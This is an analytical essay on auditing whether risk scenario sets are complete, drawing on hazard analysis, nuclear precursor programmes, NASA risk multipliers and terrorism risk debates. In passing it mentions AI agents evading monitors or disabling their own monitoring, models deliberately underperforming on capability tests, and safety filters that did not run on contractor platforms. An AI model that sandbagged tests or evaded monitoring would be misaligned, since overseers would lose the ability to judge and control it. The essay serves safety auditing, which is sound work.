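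*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing estimate for machine-learning systems. The adapted version covers situations that came up too rarely for the system to be reliable, as well as those that never came up. A scenario set could have a similar weakness if one person mentioned a scenario but nobody analysed it properly.

### What the missing mass measures

The meaning of a missing mass depends on where the draws come from. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the same formula as Böhme but draws from people using the software instead of from a fuzzer. If 200 users each run into a defect and 30 of the defects affect only one user, the formula again gives 15%, which is now the estimated chance that the next defect a user runs into will be one nobody has reported. A fuzzer's missing mass doesn't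 estimate this chance, because a fuzzer may constantly try things that no user would do.

The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29% and the average true figure was 28%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. A developer who wants an estimate that is rarely too low would have to add a safety margin. The method also needs a record of every encounter, which public bug databases don't provide because people usually report a defect once, however many users it affects.

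When the draws are analysts' submissions, the missing mass is the probability that the next submission will be a scenario not yet on the list, not the probability that an unlisted catastrophe will happen. Analysts may often mention a scenario because it was in the news and never mention a far more likely one. The 15% from the example would therefore be the wrong number for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. The probability of an unlisted catastrophe could be much higher or lower, and nothing in the 200 submissions shows which.

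The estimate also depends on who submits the scenarios. If all 200 submissions came from cybersecurity specialists, they might overlap so much that the estimated missing mass fell to 2%. That would suggest these specialists had few new ideas left, but an epidemiologist might still add ten scenarios. Böhme makes the equivalent point about fuzzing, where every statistical claim applies only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

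An auditor can run the same language model a thousand times with the same instructions, which comes closer to independent draws from one source than any group of people could. If each run produces one scenario and only five scenarios come up once, the estimated missing mass (the chance that the next run produces a new scenario) is 0.5%. That is a good reason to stop running this model with these instructions and try a different model or ask a person.

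None of these formulas accounts for severity. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that theirs counts a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch equally, and they suggest weighting defects by severity in future. An auditor could at least repeat the calculation using only the most severe scenarios. Suppose 40 of the 200 submissions describe catastrophes, and 16 of those describe a catastrophe that nobody else mentioned. The estimated missing mass among catastrophes is then 16 / 40, or 40%, compared with 15% for the whole set. With only 40 submissions, the typical error could be as large as 12 percentage points, but the auditor would still know that the search for catastrophes was far from finished.

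Even this calculation can't show how bad the missing catastrophes are. It also assumes that only chance kept them off the list, which is wrong if an opponent looks for a gap in the list and attacks there.

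## Testing the set against events it was not built from

In the English hospital trial, incident reports revealed a kind of failure that both teams had missed. An auditor can make this comparison systematic by collecting accidents and near misses that the analysts did not use, checking whether each one matches a scenario on the list, and reporting the share that does. This share is the set's validity against events. If 14 of 20 events match, the validity is 70%.

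With so few events, the figure is rough. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true share between about 46% and 88%. Even if all 20 matched, the set could still miss about 14% of events of that kind.

The auditor also has to decide what to count. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) define completeness in two ways, as the share of potential risk sources that an analysis finds and as the share of the expected loss. Suppose nine events cost $1 million each and match scenarios on the list, while a tenth costs $91 million and matches none. The list covers 90% of the events but only 9% of the losses. The share of losses is more relevant to catastrophes, although a single event can dominate it.

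A list of vague entries could match almost any event. Taylor and colleagues therefore also wanted to measure "discrimination", the share of identified risk sources that later prove to be real. This measure works for leaks and faulty valves, but it would underrate a list of catastrophes because a well-founded scenario may never happen.

### Keeping the test fair

The analysts have to freeze their list before anyone compares it with the events. Otherwise they can add each surprise after it happens, as Kaplan and Garrick noted, and the list will always seem to have covered everything. The events must also be new to the analysts. Many teams read incident reports for ideas, and the EU's Code of Practice tells AI developers to do so, but an incident that inspired an entry can't be used to test the list. The auditor can use later events or hold back a random half of the records before the analysts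 begin. If a language model wrote the list, only events after the end of its training data are safe to use.

Next, the auditor decides how closely an event must resemble a scenario to count as a match. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, explains that teams usually record only the worst variant of an accident. For example, a team may consider a pipe rupturing at ground level and recommend a barrier against vehicles, which won't help if an object dropped from a lift causes a smaller rupture. Under a loose rule, the smaller rupture still matches the scenario because both are pipe ruptures. A stricter rule, which seems more useful for safety, counts a match only if precautions against the scenario would also have worked against the event.

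Raters should apply the rule separately, without knowing who wrote the list. They have to know how each event happened, and that knowledge can make a vague entry look like a prediction. To check for this, the auditor can mix in a few invented events that the list clearly omits. A rater who finds matches for those is being too generous.

It also helps to record why each event was missing. Baybutt lists several reasons, including that the accident was outside the study's scope, that nobody on the team knew of the cause, and that the team discussed the accident but judged it not credible. Teams are especially prone to this last mistake when a process has run for years without trouble. Of these three, more brainstorming would help only when nobody knew of the cause. Baybutt also warns against treating every missed accident as proof of a poor study, since even a good team will miss some.

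### Suokas's experiments

In the 1980s, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas ran some of the few experiments that compared hazard analyses with accidents. *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985) reports tests of HAZOP and a method for analysing work tasks. Suokas had analysts study the same object independently to see how far they agreed, then compared their results with the findings of other methods to measure "coverage", and with information on actual accidents to measure "validity".

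Caseley and colleagues report that HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. They define the two measures as follows:

coverage = hazards the method found / all hazards found in the experiment that the method is meant to look for

validity = hazards in accident reports that the method found / all hazards in accident reports.

Suppose several methods together find 45 hazards of the kind HAZOP is designed to find, and HAZOP finds 40 of them, so its coverage is 89%. Accident reports then reveal 14 hazards, 10 of which HAZOP had found, so its validity is 71%. Coverage excludes hazards that no method found and hazards that HAZOP isn't designed to find, but either kind can cause an accident. An AI developer that reports 89% agreement with other experts' lists has measured something closer to coverage than to validity.

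The 71% validity figure covers only hazards that had already caused accidents and gives no information about the rest. Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may not have caused an accident even by the time a system is retired.

The experiments also showed how much results depend on the analysts. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. Suokas judged the importance of omissions partly by the number of accidents and days of absence from work, which is a simple way to give more weight to missed hazards that cause serious injuries.

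A later study, Suokas and Pyy's *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (1988), used more events but a weaker test. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They broke each event down into its contributing factors, then judged which factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis.

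| Type of contributing factor | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical | 66% |
| Human | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All | 55% |

These figures are probably too high, because there was no frozen list and people who know what caused an accident easily overestimate how obvious the cause was. The ranking is more convincing. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of what the process was doing were the hardest factors to identify. Suokas and Pyy expected the methods to cover management and information factors mostly in general terms. Under a loose rule, an entry such as "poor supervision" might count as a match even if it wouldn't help anyone prevent the accident.

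The 55% is a share of contributing factors, so it doesn't convert directly into a share of accidents. Suppose each accident has three factors and the methods find each one independently with a probability of 55%. They would find all three in 17% of accidents and at least one in 91%. Finding one factor may be enough to prevent an accident, if the accident couldn't happen without it. A reported validity is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor says whether it is a share of factors or of whole scenarios.

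### Accidents that site reports left out

European law requires sites that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to write a safety report identifying the major accidents that could happen there. Paltrinieri examined two disasters that were missing from such reports. In 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion in damage. The worst scenario in the site's reports was a fire in the ammonium nitrate store. In 2005, a cloud of fuel vapour exploded at the Buncefield oil depot in England, causing £1 billion in damage. The worst scenario in that site's reports was a burning pool of petrol.

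Both reports included the right substance but the wrong kind of event. They covered both disasters if a match requires only the same substance, but neither if it also requires the same kind of event. The stricter rule is clearly better here, because planners had used such worst cases to decide how far homes should be from a site.

Severe ammonium nitrate explosions had occurred decades before Toulouse, and vapour clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s. A search of accident records would have turned up both scenarios. Yet when Paltrinieri applied an advanced hazard-identification method to the two sites after the disasters, it also failed to identify what had happened. *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters*, by Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues (2012), calls such scenarios "atypical" because they deviate from normal expectations,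 although these two were less unusual in the historical record than the word suggests.

Paltrinieri's remedy was a procedure for adding scenarios from past accidents, near misses and scientific reports. It produced a more complete overview of hazards than a conventional technique when applied to natural gas terminals and carbon capture. Measuring how much of the remaining gap it closes would require comparing its scenarios with later accidents. Paltrinieri accepts that it can't identify an event that has never occurred and has left no early signs.

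Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing unknown risk*, call the difference between foreseen and actual accidents the "scenario gap". They discuss an inventory of 44 uncontrolled risks in the Dutch chemical industry, drawn from regulators' experience, and class 42 as partly known. This suggests companies could close some of the gap by investigating things they have already partly noticed. But regulators can only list risks they at least suspect, so the inventory was bound to contain few complete unknowns.

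These cases show that official scenario sets can omit disasters with clear precedents. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers chose disasters that the sets had missed. To calculate validity, someone would also need to collect the major accidents that site reports had correctly described.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Reactor accidents are too rare to test a nuclear risk assessment directly. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that if an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without one is negligible evidence that it is right. A plant that was a thousand times more dangerous would still have a 96% chance of running for forty years without an accident.

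The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets more evidence by studying events that could have led to an accident, through its Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which began in 1979. NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2007) describes how staff search plants' event reports and inspection reports for events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and for periods when safety equipment was unavailable or degraded, even if nothing happened. For an event, staff calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. For an equipment problem, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage.

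Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is under repair. If the other generator has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and staff then have a 1 in 5 chance of not restoring power in time, the probability of core damage is 1 in 500. The programme counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000, so this event would be a significant precursor.

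*The Accident Sequence Precursor program*, a review of reactor events from 1984 and 1985, compared those events with the main accident scenarios in risk models. Providing this "partial check" is one of the programme's aims. For boiling water reactors, the sequences behind the significant events were reasonably consistent with the models. For pressurised water reactors, the models predicted accidents in which a small break drains cooling water from the reactor. Such accidents had contributed to earlier events, but none appeared in the 1984 and 1985 events. Their absence over two years is only a weak reason to doubt the models and does not justify removing the scenario.

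For an auditor of coverage, events that don't fit the models matter more than predicted events that don't occur. The programme can miss some of the events that don't fit, because staff use risk models to calculate the probabilities. If a model lacks the route from an event to core damage, the event may get a low score and drop out. The auditor would have to read the event reports before staff score them and look for routes that the plant's own model lacks. Later NRC documents list feedback to improve the agency's models among the programme's aims, so some omissions should at least get fixed.

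Chemical companies can make a similar comparison using financial losses. Stevens (1992) compared the losses analysts expected at storage sites, based on HAZOP studies, with a 33-year record of large losses. Stevens notes that a single plant's own history can be used to check only the frequent losses, which leaves out the catastrophes.

### NASA's allowance

NASA has to judge new spacecraft before they have any record of flights or near misses. Early risk estimates for older systems proved too low, so NASA uses a multiplier to allow for "unknown and underappreciated" risks. The multiplier is the failure rate in the older systems' later record divided by the rate analysts first calculated.

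Suppose engineers expected to lose one spacecraft in 200 flights and then lost two in the first 100. The actual rate was 1 in 50, so the multiplier is 4, and three quarters of the risk was missing from the estimate. If the same engineers calculate a risk of 1 in 400 for their next spacecraft, they should plan for 1 in 100. The multiplier should be largest for the first flights, because engineers fix faults as they find them.

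An analyst could use a number of this kind for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. In the earlier example, the regulator's limit was 10 in 10,000 and the analysis gave an upper bound of 6 in 10,000, so the verdict was "safe". Multiplying that upper bound by anything above about 1.7 would overturn the verdict.

The multiplier doesn't measure coverage, however, because it reflects both missing scenarios and scenarios that analysts had listed but underrated. NASA lost two space shuttles in 135 flights, *Challenger* because of a failed seal in a booster rocket and *Columbia* because of foam that broke off the fuel tank. Engineers had seen damaged seals and foam loss on earlier flights, so a longer list of scenarios might not have prevented either disaster.

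A multiplier can also be imprecise. Two losses in 100 flights are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%, so the multiplier of 4 in the example could really be 0.5 or 14. Analysts' estimates may differ by even more. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams used the same data to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release, and their answers commonly differed by a factor of more than 1,000. A multiplier derived from one team's estimates may therefore be useless for correcting another's.

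AI catastrophes have no established early estimates and no later records to compare them with. Borrowing a multiplier from spacecraft would be better than entering zero for the risk from missing scenarios, but nobody could tell whether it was close to the right value. A developer could calculate its own multiplier for frequent events, such as users getting around a safeguard, by comparing the number it forecast with the number that occurred.

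### What AI incident records could supply

Two public sources could supply events for testing AI scenario sets. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm from AI systems, largely from the news. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles. An auditor could take a developer's scenario set from January, collect the incidents that became public over the following year, remove those outside the agreed scope, and give the rest to the raters. An incident covered by several articles should count once.

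The first obstacle is obtaining a fixed list of scenarios to test. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly because what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. If a framework contains only categories, almost any incident will match one, so the developer would first have to write down specific scenarios, even if only the auditor saw them.

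Reporting bias is harder to deal with. Journalists can see a chatbot's embarrassing answer, but they rarely learn that an AI agent deleted files inside a company. For example, the list might cover 90% of a year's incidents in public products but only 25% of those inside companies.

| | Incidents | Covered by the list | Reported | Reported and covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public products | 60 | 54 | 30 | 27 |
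| Inside companies | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 64 (64%) | 34 | 28 (82%) |

The database would give a validity of 82% when the true figure is 64%. If a list covered internal incidents better than public ones, the database would understate its validity. Reporting results separately for each setting helps, although four internal incidents are too few to give a reliable percentage. Confidential incident logs from developers and their customers would help more, if the auditor can check whether staff record everything.

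Anthropic's filters did not run on certain contractor platforms, and the score for that gap would depend on the matching rule. "Biological weapons" was on the company's list, so the gap would count as covered if events were matched by category, but as a miss if a scenario had to match who had access and which safeguard failed. Like Toulouse, this case was noticed because something had gone wrong, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

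Rae and colleagues cite an observation by McDermid, a co-author, that risk assessments seldom anticipate the events that cause losses in large information technology systems. The observation is general and gives no measured proportion, but it is relevant to AI because AI models increasingly run inside such systems.

Even a perfect score on small incidents would be weak evidence that the list covers catastrophes that have never happened. If 1,000 incidents in a row matched the list, unlisted kinds would probably make up less than about 3 in 1,000 incidents, but a catastrophe could be far rarer than that. It may also happen in a different way from small incidents. For example, a list that covers every wrong answer about a refund could still omit an AI system that disables its own monitoring.

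Some small incidents are more informative than others because they begin the same way a catastrophe would. If an AI agent gets past one monitor and a second monitor stops it, an auditor can ask what would have happened without the second monitor and check whether the set includes that sequence of events. This is the NRC's approach without the probabilities, which can't be estimated because nobody has a reliable model of the remaining steps. The check can still reveal a missing scenario before anyone is hurt.

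## Whether completeness can be verified against adaptive adversaries and new technologies

A scenario set could match every past incident and still omit an attack designed to avoid it, or a failure that only a new kind of machine can have. Some critics therefore argue that nobody can ever verify that a set is complete. They make at least four arguments, which need separate answers because an argument against *proof* of completeness may not weaken the evidence from blind lists and incident records.

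### What would never occur to the authors

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Applied to scenario sets, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can list only the scenarios that occur to them.
2. Some possible catastrophes may never occur to the authors of a set.
3. Therefore the authors can't establish, just by thinking harder, that their set is complete.

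The second premise is false for a system with fixed rules, such as a pair of dice, where anyone can list all 36 outcomes. But the premise is hard to deny for anything that involves people, weather or internet-connected software. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) names three classes of nuclear terrorism (a home-made bomb, a device that spreads or emits radiation, and sabotage of a nuclear facility) and states that its classes of scenarios are "not collectively exhaustive".

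Schelling made his remark about lists to recommend war games, though quoted alone it sounds like a reason to give up on lists. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) traces it to "The Role of War Games and Exercises", his essay in a 1987 book on managing nuclear forces. He thought careful analysis could in principle produce most of what people learn from a game. The exception was whatever would never have occurred to the analyst, which a game can supply because somebody else is making the moves.

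The original essay contains the best reply to Schelling's argument, which is that the limit applies to one person's unaided imagination, and a second person may think of what the first never would. A mechanical procedure can also help. The grid of AI disasters described earlier produced 1,024 combinations, and its author need not have thought of each one. A group is still limited, because it can't list a scenario that none of its members would think of and none of its procedures would generate. Schelling's argument therefore rules out proving completeness by reflection, but it is no objection to evidence from outsiders.

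### An opponent who chooses the gap

The next argument is more damaging because it concerns how much a nearly complete list is worth:

1. The set omits at least one workable route to the harm.
2. An opponent can find that route and switch to it.
3. Therefore the opponent succeeds, however small the share of routes that is missing.

Suppose there are ten equally likely routes, and a defender has listed and blocked nine. A random hazard, such as a storm or a worn part, now gets through only 10% of the time, but an opponent who can see the gap and switch routes freely still gets through every time.

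Real opponents often can't see the gap, so they have to search for it. Suppose an attacker tries the ten routes in random order without repeating any. After each failed attempt, the police may make an arrest or the company may close the account, which would end the campaign.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance that the attacker eventually gets through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
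| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% |

The second premise is therefore a matter of degree. An attacker who can try thousands of phrasings on an anonymous chatbot account is close to the top row, while one who has to break into a guarded building is closer to the bottom. If the tenth route needs a laboratory and a trained team, most attackers can't switch to it even if they know about it. An auditor who reports that a set covers 90% of routes should also report how easily an attacker can look for the rest.

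Attackers may use a risk assessment to choose their attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The attacker chooses the third, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker, who has no idea which attack would succeed, picks whichever one the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. A random ranking would have been just as accurate, because this attacker would have followed it too.

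This is a reason for an AI developer to publish less and show its detailed scenarios to an auditor in confidence. But outside readers can't point out omissions in a list they haven't seen.

### Attackers who know more than the defender

Secrecy isn't enough, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides initially believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths to 200,000 at whichever one is attacked.

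A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends defending only against that. Working through their figures shows when this advice is good.

| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender protects lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
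| Whether each plan will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can limit the damage by splitting the budget. Brown and Cox recommend the general form of this approach, robust optimisation, in which the defender considers everything the attacker might know and chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

They also describe the bottom row as having the lowest risk to the defender, because an attacker who finds that neither plan will work gives up, which happens 28% of the time. But discouraging attempts reduces risk only if some of them would have worked. Every attack that goes ahead in the bottom row succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% in the top row.

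Past attacks can mislead the defender as well. Brown and Cox give invented records for two groups of attackers.

| | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B, but A has the higher overall success rate because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only the totals will conclude that A is the greater danger and strengthen the defences against it. If the new defences push everyone towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. An AI developer could make the same mistake with an incident log that records which safeguard people attacked but not how skilled they were.

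In all these examples, the defender at least knows that A and B exist. Splitting the budget between them does not protect against a plan C that nobody has listed.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran into these problems with its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, a computer model of deliberate releases of 28 biological agents. Specialists estimated how likely terrorists were to make each choice along an event tree, and the model combined these estimates with calculations of the resulting harm.

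In 2008, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a critical review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Its committee thought it was fundamentally wrong to treat terrorists' decisions purely as random events, as analysts do with natural disasters. Terrorists watch the country's defences and adjust to them, so analysts should calculate the probability that they choose a particular attack instead of having experts supply it. The committee also found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity in the department's assessment, and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until the department had corrected its faults.

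The committee offered three alternative models. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and picks the best response, and the defender then reacts with whatever the investments made available.

DHS (2008), responding to a draft of the review, argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and thinking when they gave their probabilities, and that one of the committee's members had accepted that analysts could do this. It also objected that the alternative models assumed an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most harm, which even the US government couldn't always predict after years of building such models. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve. DHS said it had no such data, and that without it the exercise became worst-case planning.

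DHS also commissioned two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll specialists, and attached a DHS letter about the committee's recommendation to the poll. From the poll and the literature, DHS concluded that using experts' probability estimates for terrorists' decisions was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied to Ezell that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than they do. This is a good answer to the claim that expert judgement solves the problem. Ezell had also objected that nobody had shown that the methods in Brown and Cox's "toy examples" would work on a realistic scale. They answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, which is true but doesn't show how often the conventional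 method gives bad advice in practice.

Ezell cited a US project for forecasting political crises that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of that project, which found that simple models could come close to the target by relying largely on what had happened before. Such models miss every new outbreak of conflict. Suppose conflict starts in five of 100 countries and ends in another five. A forecast of "no change" is right for 90 countries but misses all ten changes, which are what people need a forecast for. A scenario set that covers 90% of incidents could likewise miss every new kind of incident if most incidents are repeats.

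Neither side was independent of the earlier dispute. Brown had sat on the Council's committee, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had helped write the 2010 article that Brown and Cox criticized. The exchange clarified the arguments but didn't test either approach against real attacks.

DHS's objection to worst-case planning is partly valid when the aim is to estimate risk, since few attackers know everything. It is less valid when the aim is to find gaps, because modelling a very well-informed attacker will at least reveal the weakest listed defence. But the modelled attacker can choose only from the options that analysts have entered. Analysts would not have found a twenty-ninth agent to add to the assessment by using either this kind of model or expert probabilities.

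The way DHS presented the results made such an omission harder to see. It expressed each agent's risk as a share of the assessment's total, which it set at 100, so the listed agents would add up to 100 even if the worst one were missing. The committee disliked this scale because it hid the actual probabilities and casualties. DHS replied that its White House readers wanted relative figures.

Two of the committee's other suggestions are relevant to missing entries. It wanted DHS to have a quick way of assessing newly recognised threats, including engineered agents. In the chapter on intelligent adversaries, published by the National Academies, it also discussed exercises in which a red team plays the terrorists and tries to win. The team can propose an attack that isn't in the model if the rules of the exercise allow it.

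### Failures that current knowledge can't describe

A list of scenarios can miss accidents even when there is no adversary. Engineers use theories and tests to work out how a machine can fail, and some of the assumptions behind these are false even though the evidence supports them. The list will omit any failure that happens because one of these assumptions is false, and the engineers can't tell in advance which ones are. New technologies rest on more untested assumptions and have a shorter record for correcting them. By this argument, nobody can show that a list of failures for a new technology is complete.

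In *737-Cabriolet*, the sociologist John Downer (2011) calls the results "epistemic accidents". The title refers to an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Engineers had expected any crack in the fuselage to grow slowly, or to open a small flap that would let the air out safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along the same joint linked up. Downer argues that the engineers' belief was false but reasonable, so the accident doesn't show that anyone was careless.

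This argument is convincing about causes but weaker against a list of effects. Without foreseeing the linked cracks, an analyst could have written down "the cabin loses a large section of its skin" and asked whether the crew could still land, which in this case they could. An auditor can likewise ask what would happen if an AI developer's monitoring stopped working, without knowing why it would stop.

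Auditors can also easily mistake a neglected failure for an unknowable one. Garrick attributes the loss of cooling at Fukushima's Unit 1 reactor in 2011 to an incomplete understanding of how the valves' safety logic would work in degraded conditions. People had designed that logic, so someone could have worked through it beforehand. Before accepting that a missing scenario lay beyond current knowledge, an auditor should check whether the design documents already contained it.

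The other reply is that engineers learn something from epistemic accidents, as Downer accepts. A design that stays much the same for decades should therefore produce fewer of them. A developer can check for this by counting the times a model surprises people. If there are 12 surprises in its first three months, six in the next three and two in the three after that, the decline is evidence that people are learning how it fails. But this evidence applies to that model as people currently use it, and is weaker for a new model or for the same model with new tools.

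Frontier AI is a hard case on both counts. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment works where analysts can specify and bound the ways of failing in advance, as in nuclear power and aerospace, but that analysts can't do this for general-purpose systems in open-ended environments. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error in their output, so the count of surprises may fall partly because nobody noticed some of them. Jackson and colleagues see these problems as a reason to adapt risk modelling rather than abandon it, and they set out a research agenda for adapting it.

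### Probabilities for possibilities nobody has in mind

The last argument is that standard decision theory starts from a fixed set of possibilities, and Bayes' theorem only redistributes probability within that set. The theory has no rule for how much probability to assign to possibilities that analysts are unaware of. If no agreed rule exists, nobody can show that the total probability of the missing scenarios is small enough to leave them out.

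In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed that when people discover a new possibility, they should keep the ratios between their old probabilities. Suppose analysts think that the next accident at a plant has a 60% chance of being a leak and a 40% chance of being a fire. They then realise that an explosion is possible and give it 20%. Under this rule, the leak falls to 48% and the fire to 32%, which keeps the ratio at three to two. The rule doesn't provide a way to choose the 20%.

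Even the part about ratios is disputed. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't generally require the ratios to stay fixed, because discovering a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. For example, if the analysts discover the explosion by learning that the plant stores more fuel than they thought, fire should become more probable relative to leaks.

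One reply is that people can bet on something they can't describe. In a later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and whose choices reveal how much weight they give to that prospect. So a probability for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row isn't meaningless, but it can still be badly wrong. One analyst could enter 0.1% and another 10%, and both could be internally consistent.

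Better mathematics is unlikely to show whether a list of attack scenarios is complete. The National Research Council's committee had to consider alternatives to probability theory, such as fuzzy logic, for handling large uncertainties, and concluded that none was needed. That seems right for uncertainty about attacks already listed. But the difficulty with unlisted attacks is a lack of information, which no mathematical method can supply.

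But a decision maker may not need an exact figure. In the example from the nuclear-waste literature, the "safe" verdict held as long as unlisted routes added no more than 4 in 10,000 to the risk. Two analysts who estimate 1 and 2 in 10,000 would therefore make the same decision. If they estimate 1 and 50 in 10,000, they at least know what to argue about, and a record of past surprises in similar systems may show that one estimate is unreasonable.

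### Strategies that avoid listing everything

Engineers often look for protection that works whatever the cause, so that they don't have to list every cause.

The simplest approach is to limit the harm itself, whatever causes it. A site that never holds more than five tonnes of a toxic chemical can't release fifty, whether the cause is a fire, an earthquake or a saboteur. This assumes that the limit holds and that all the harm comes from the thing it limits. Even five tonnes could explode and rupture a neighbour's much larger tank. Similarly, an AI agent with £10,000 in its account may be unable to spend more than that, but it could still do greater harm if it can sign a contract for £1 million or delete a customer's records.

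Brown and Cox favour resilience, which means designing a system to keep working, or recover quickly, after a wide range of disruptions. Analysts can list what might be lost instead of who or what might cause the loss. A power company with 500 substations can simulate the loss of each one, and then of all 124,750 pairs. An attacker gains nothing from inventing a new way to disable a substation if the company can already manage without it. These simulations assume that only one or two substations are lost, so they would not cover a fault in control software that all 500 share. Garrick similarly wants nuclear plants to have detailed recovery models, which would help train operators to improvise in accidents beyond those the plant was designed for.

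Another strategy is to guard a step that every route must include. Suppose a checkpoint stops 99% of the attempts that reach it. If every route goes through it, only 1% of attempts succeed, and defenders don't need to know how many routes there are. If 5% of attempts happen to go around it, about 6% succeed. But an opponent who knows the way around succeeds every time, so defenders again need to know whether they have covered every route.

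The claim that every route passes a given checkpoint is therefore a claim of completeness. Sometimes there is a good physical reason to believe it. A home-made nuclear bomb needs fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so guarding the world's stocks works even against bomb plots that nobody has imagined. But this checkpoint covers only bombs. It misses two of the National Academies' three classes of nuclear terrorism, radiological devices and sabotage, which don't need one. In other cases, the claim depends only on how people have arranged things. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons looked like a checkpoint until the company found that they didn't run on its contractors' platforms.

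AI developers have often argued instead that a model lacks an ability it would need to cause a catastrophe. This argument holds only if every route to catastrophe requires that ability. METR objected to Anthropic's argument about automated research on this point, saying that AI could dramatically speed up progress without automating all of it. The tests must also be able to detect the ability, so testers have to try hard enough to elicit it and the model must not deliberately underperform. Finally, the model must still lack the ability after customers give it tools or train it further.

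It is harder to show that a model cannot do a dangerous task when attackers can try repeatedly. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 independent tests, but a user who can try 500 times and recognise a success has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one. Anyone arguing that a model is unable to do a task should therefore state how many attempts an attacker could make, and testers should make at least as many.

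Finally, a developer can leave a margin, either by keeping the calculated risk below the limit or by building in more strength than the listed scenarios require. This assumes that the margin is larger than whatever the list is missing. NASA bases the size of its allowance for unknown risks on the record of older spacecraft, but a new technology has no such record. Margins on probability are also a poor defence against an opponent. In the example with ten routes, a cautious defender might triple the calculated 10% to 30%, but an attacker who can see the gap still gets through 100% of the time.

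A margin of physical strength is more robust because it works whatever causes the high load. But as with the copper canister, strength under load doesn't show whether something will resist corrosion.

All these strategies replace a long list of scenarios with a shorter claim, such as "all the harm comes from this tank" or "nobody can do it without this material". The shorter claim is usually easier to test, because an outsider can look for a single exception instead of rebuilding the whole scenario set. Combining strategies helps when their assumptions differ. A spending limit and a human check on contracts fail for different reasons, but two filters that run on the same platforms may both be missing on other platforms.

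### Proof and useful evidence

Schelling's and Downer's arguments both rule out proof that a list is complete, except in systems whose rules are fixed and known. They don't invalidate most evidence short of proof. If a capable outside team finds no new scenarios, or every new incident over a year matches the list, confidence should still rise, though by less if the technology has recently undergone a major change.

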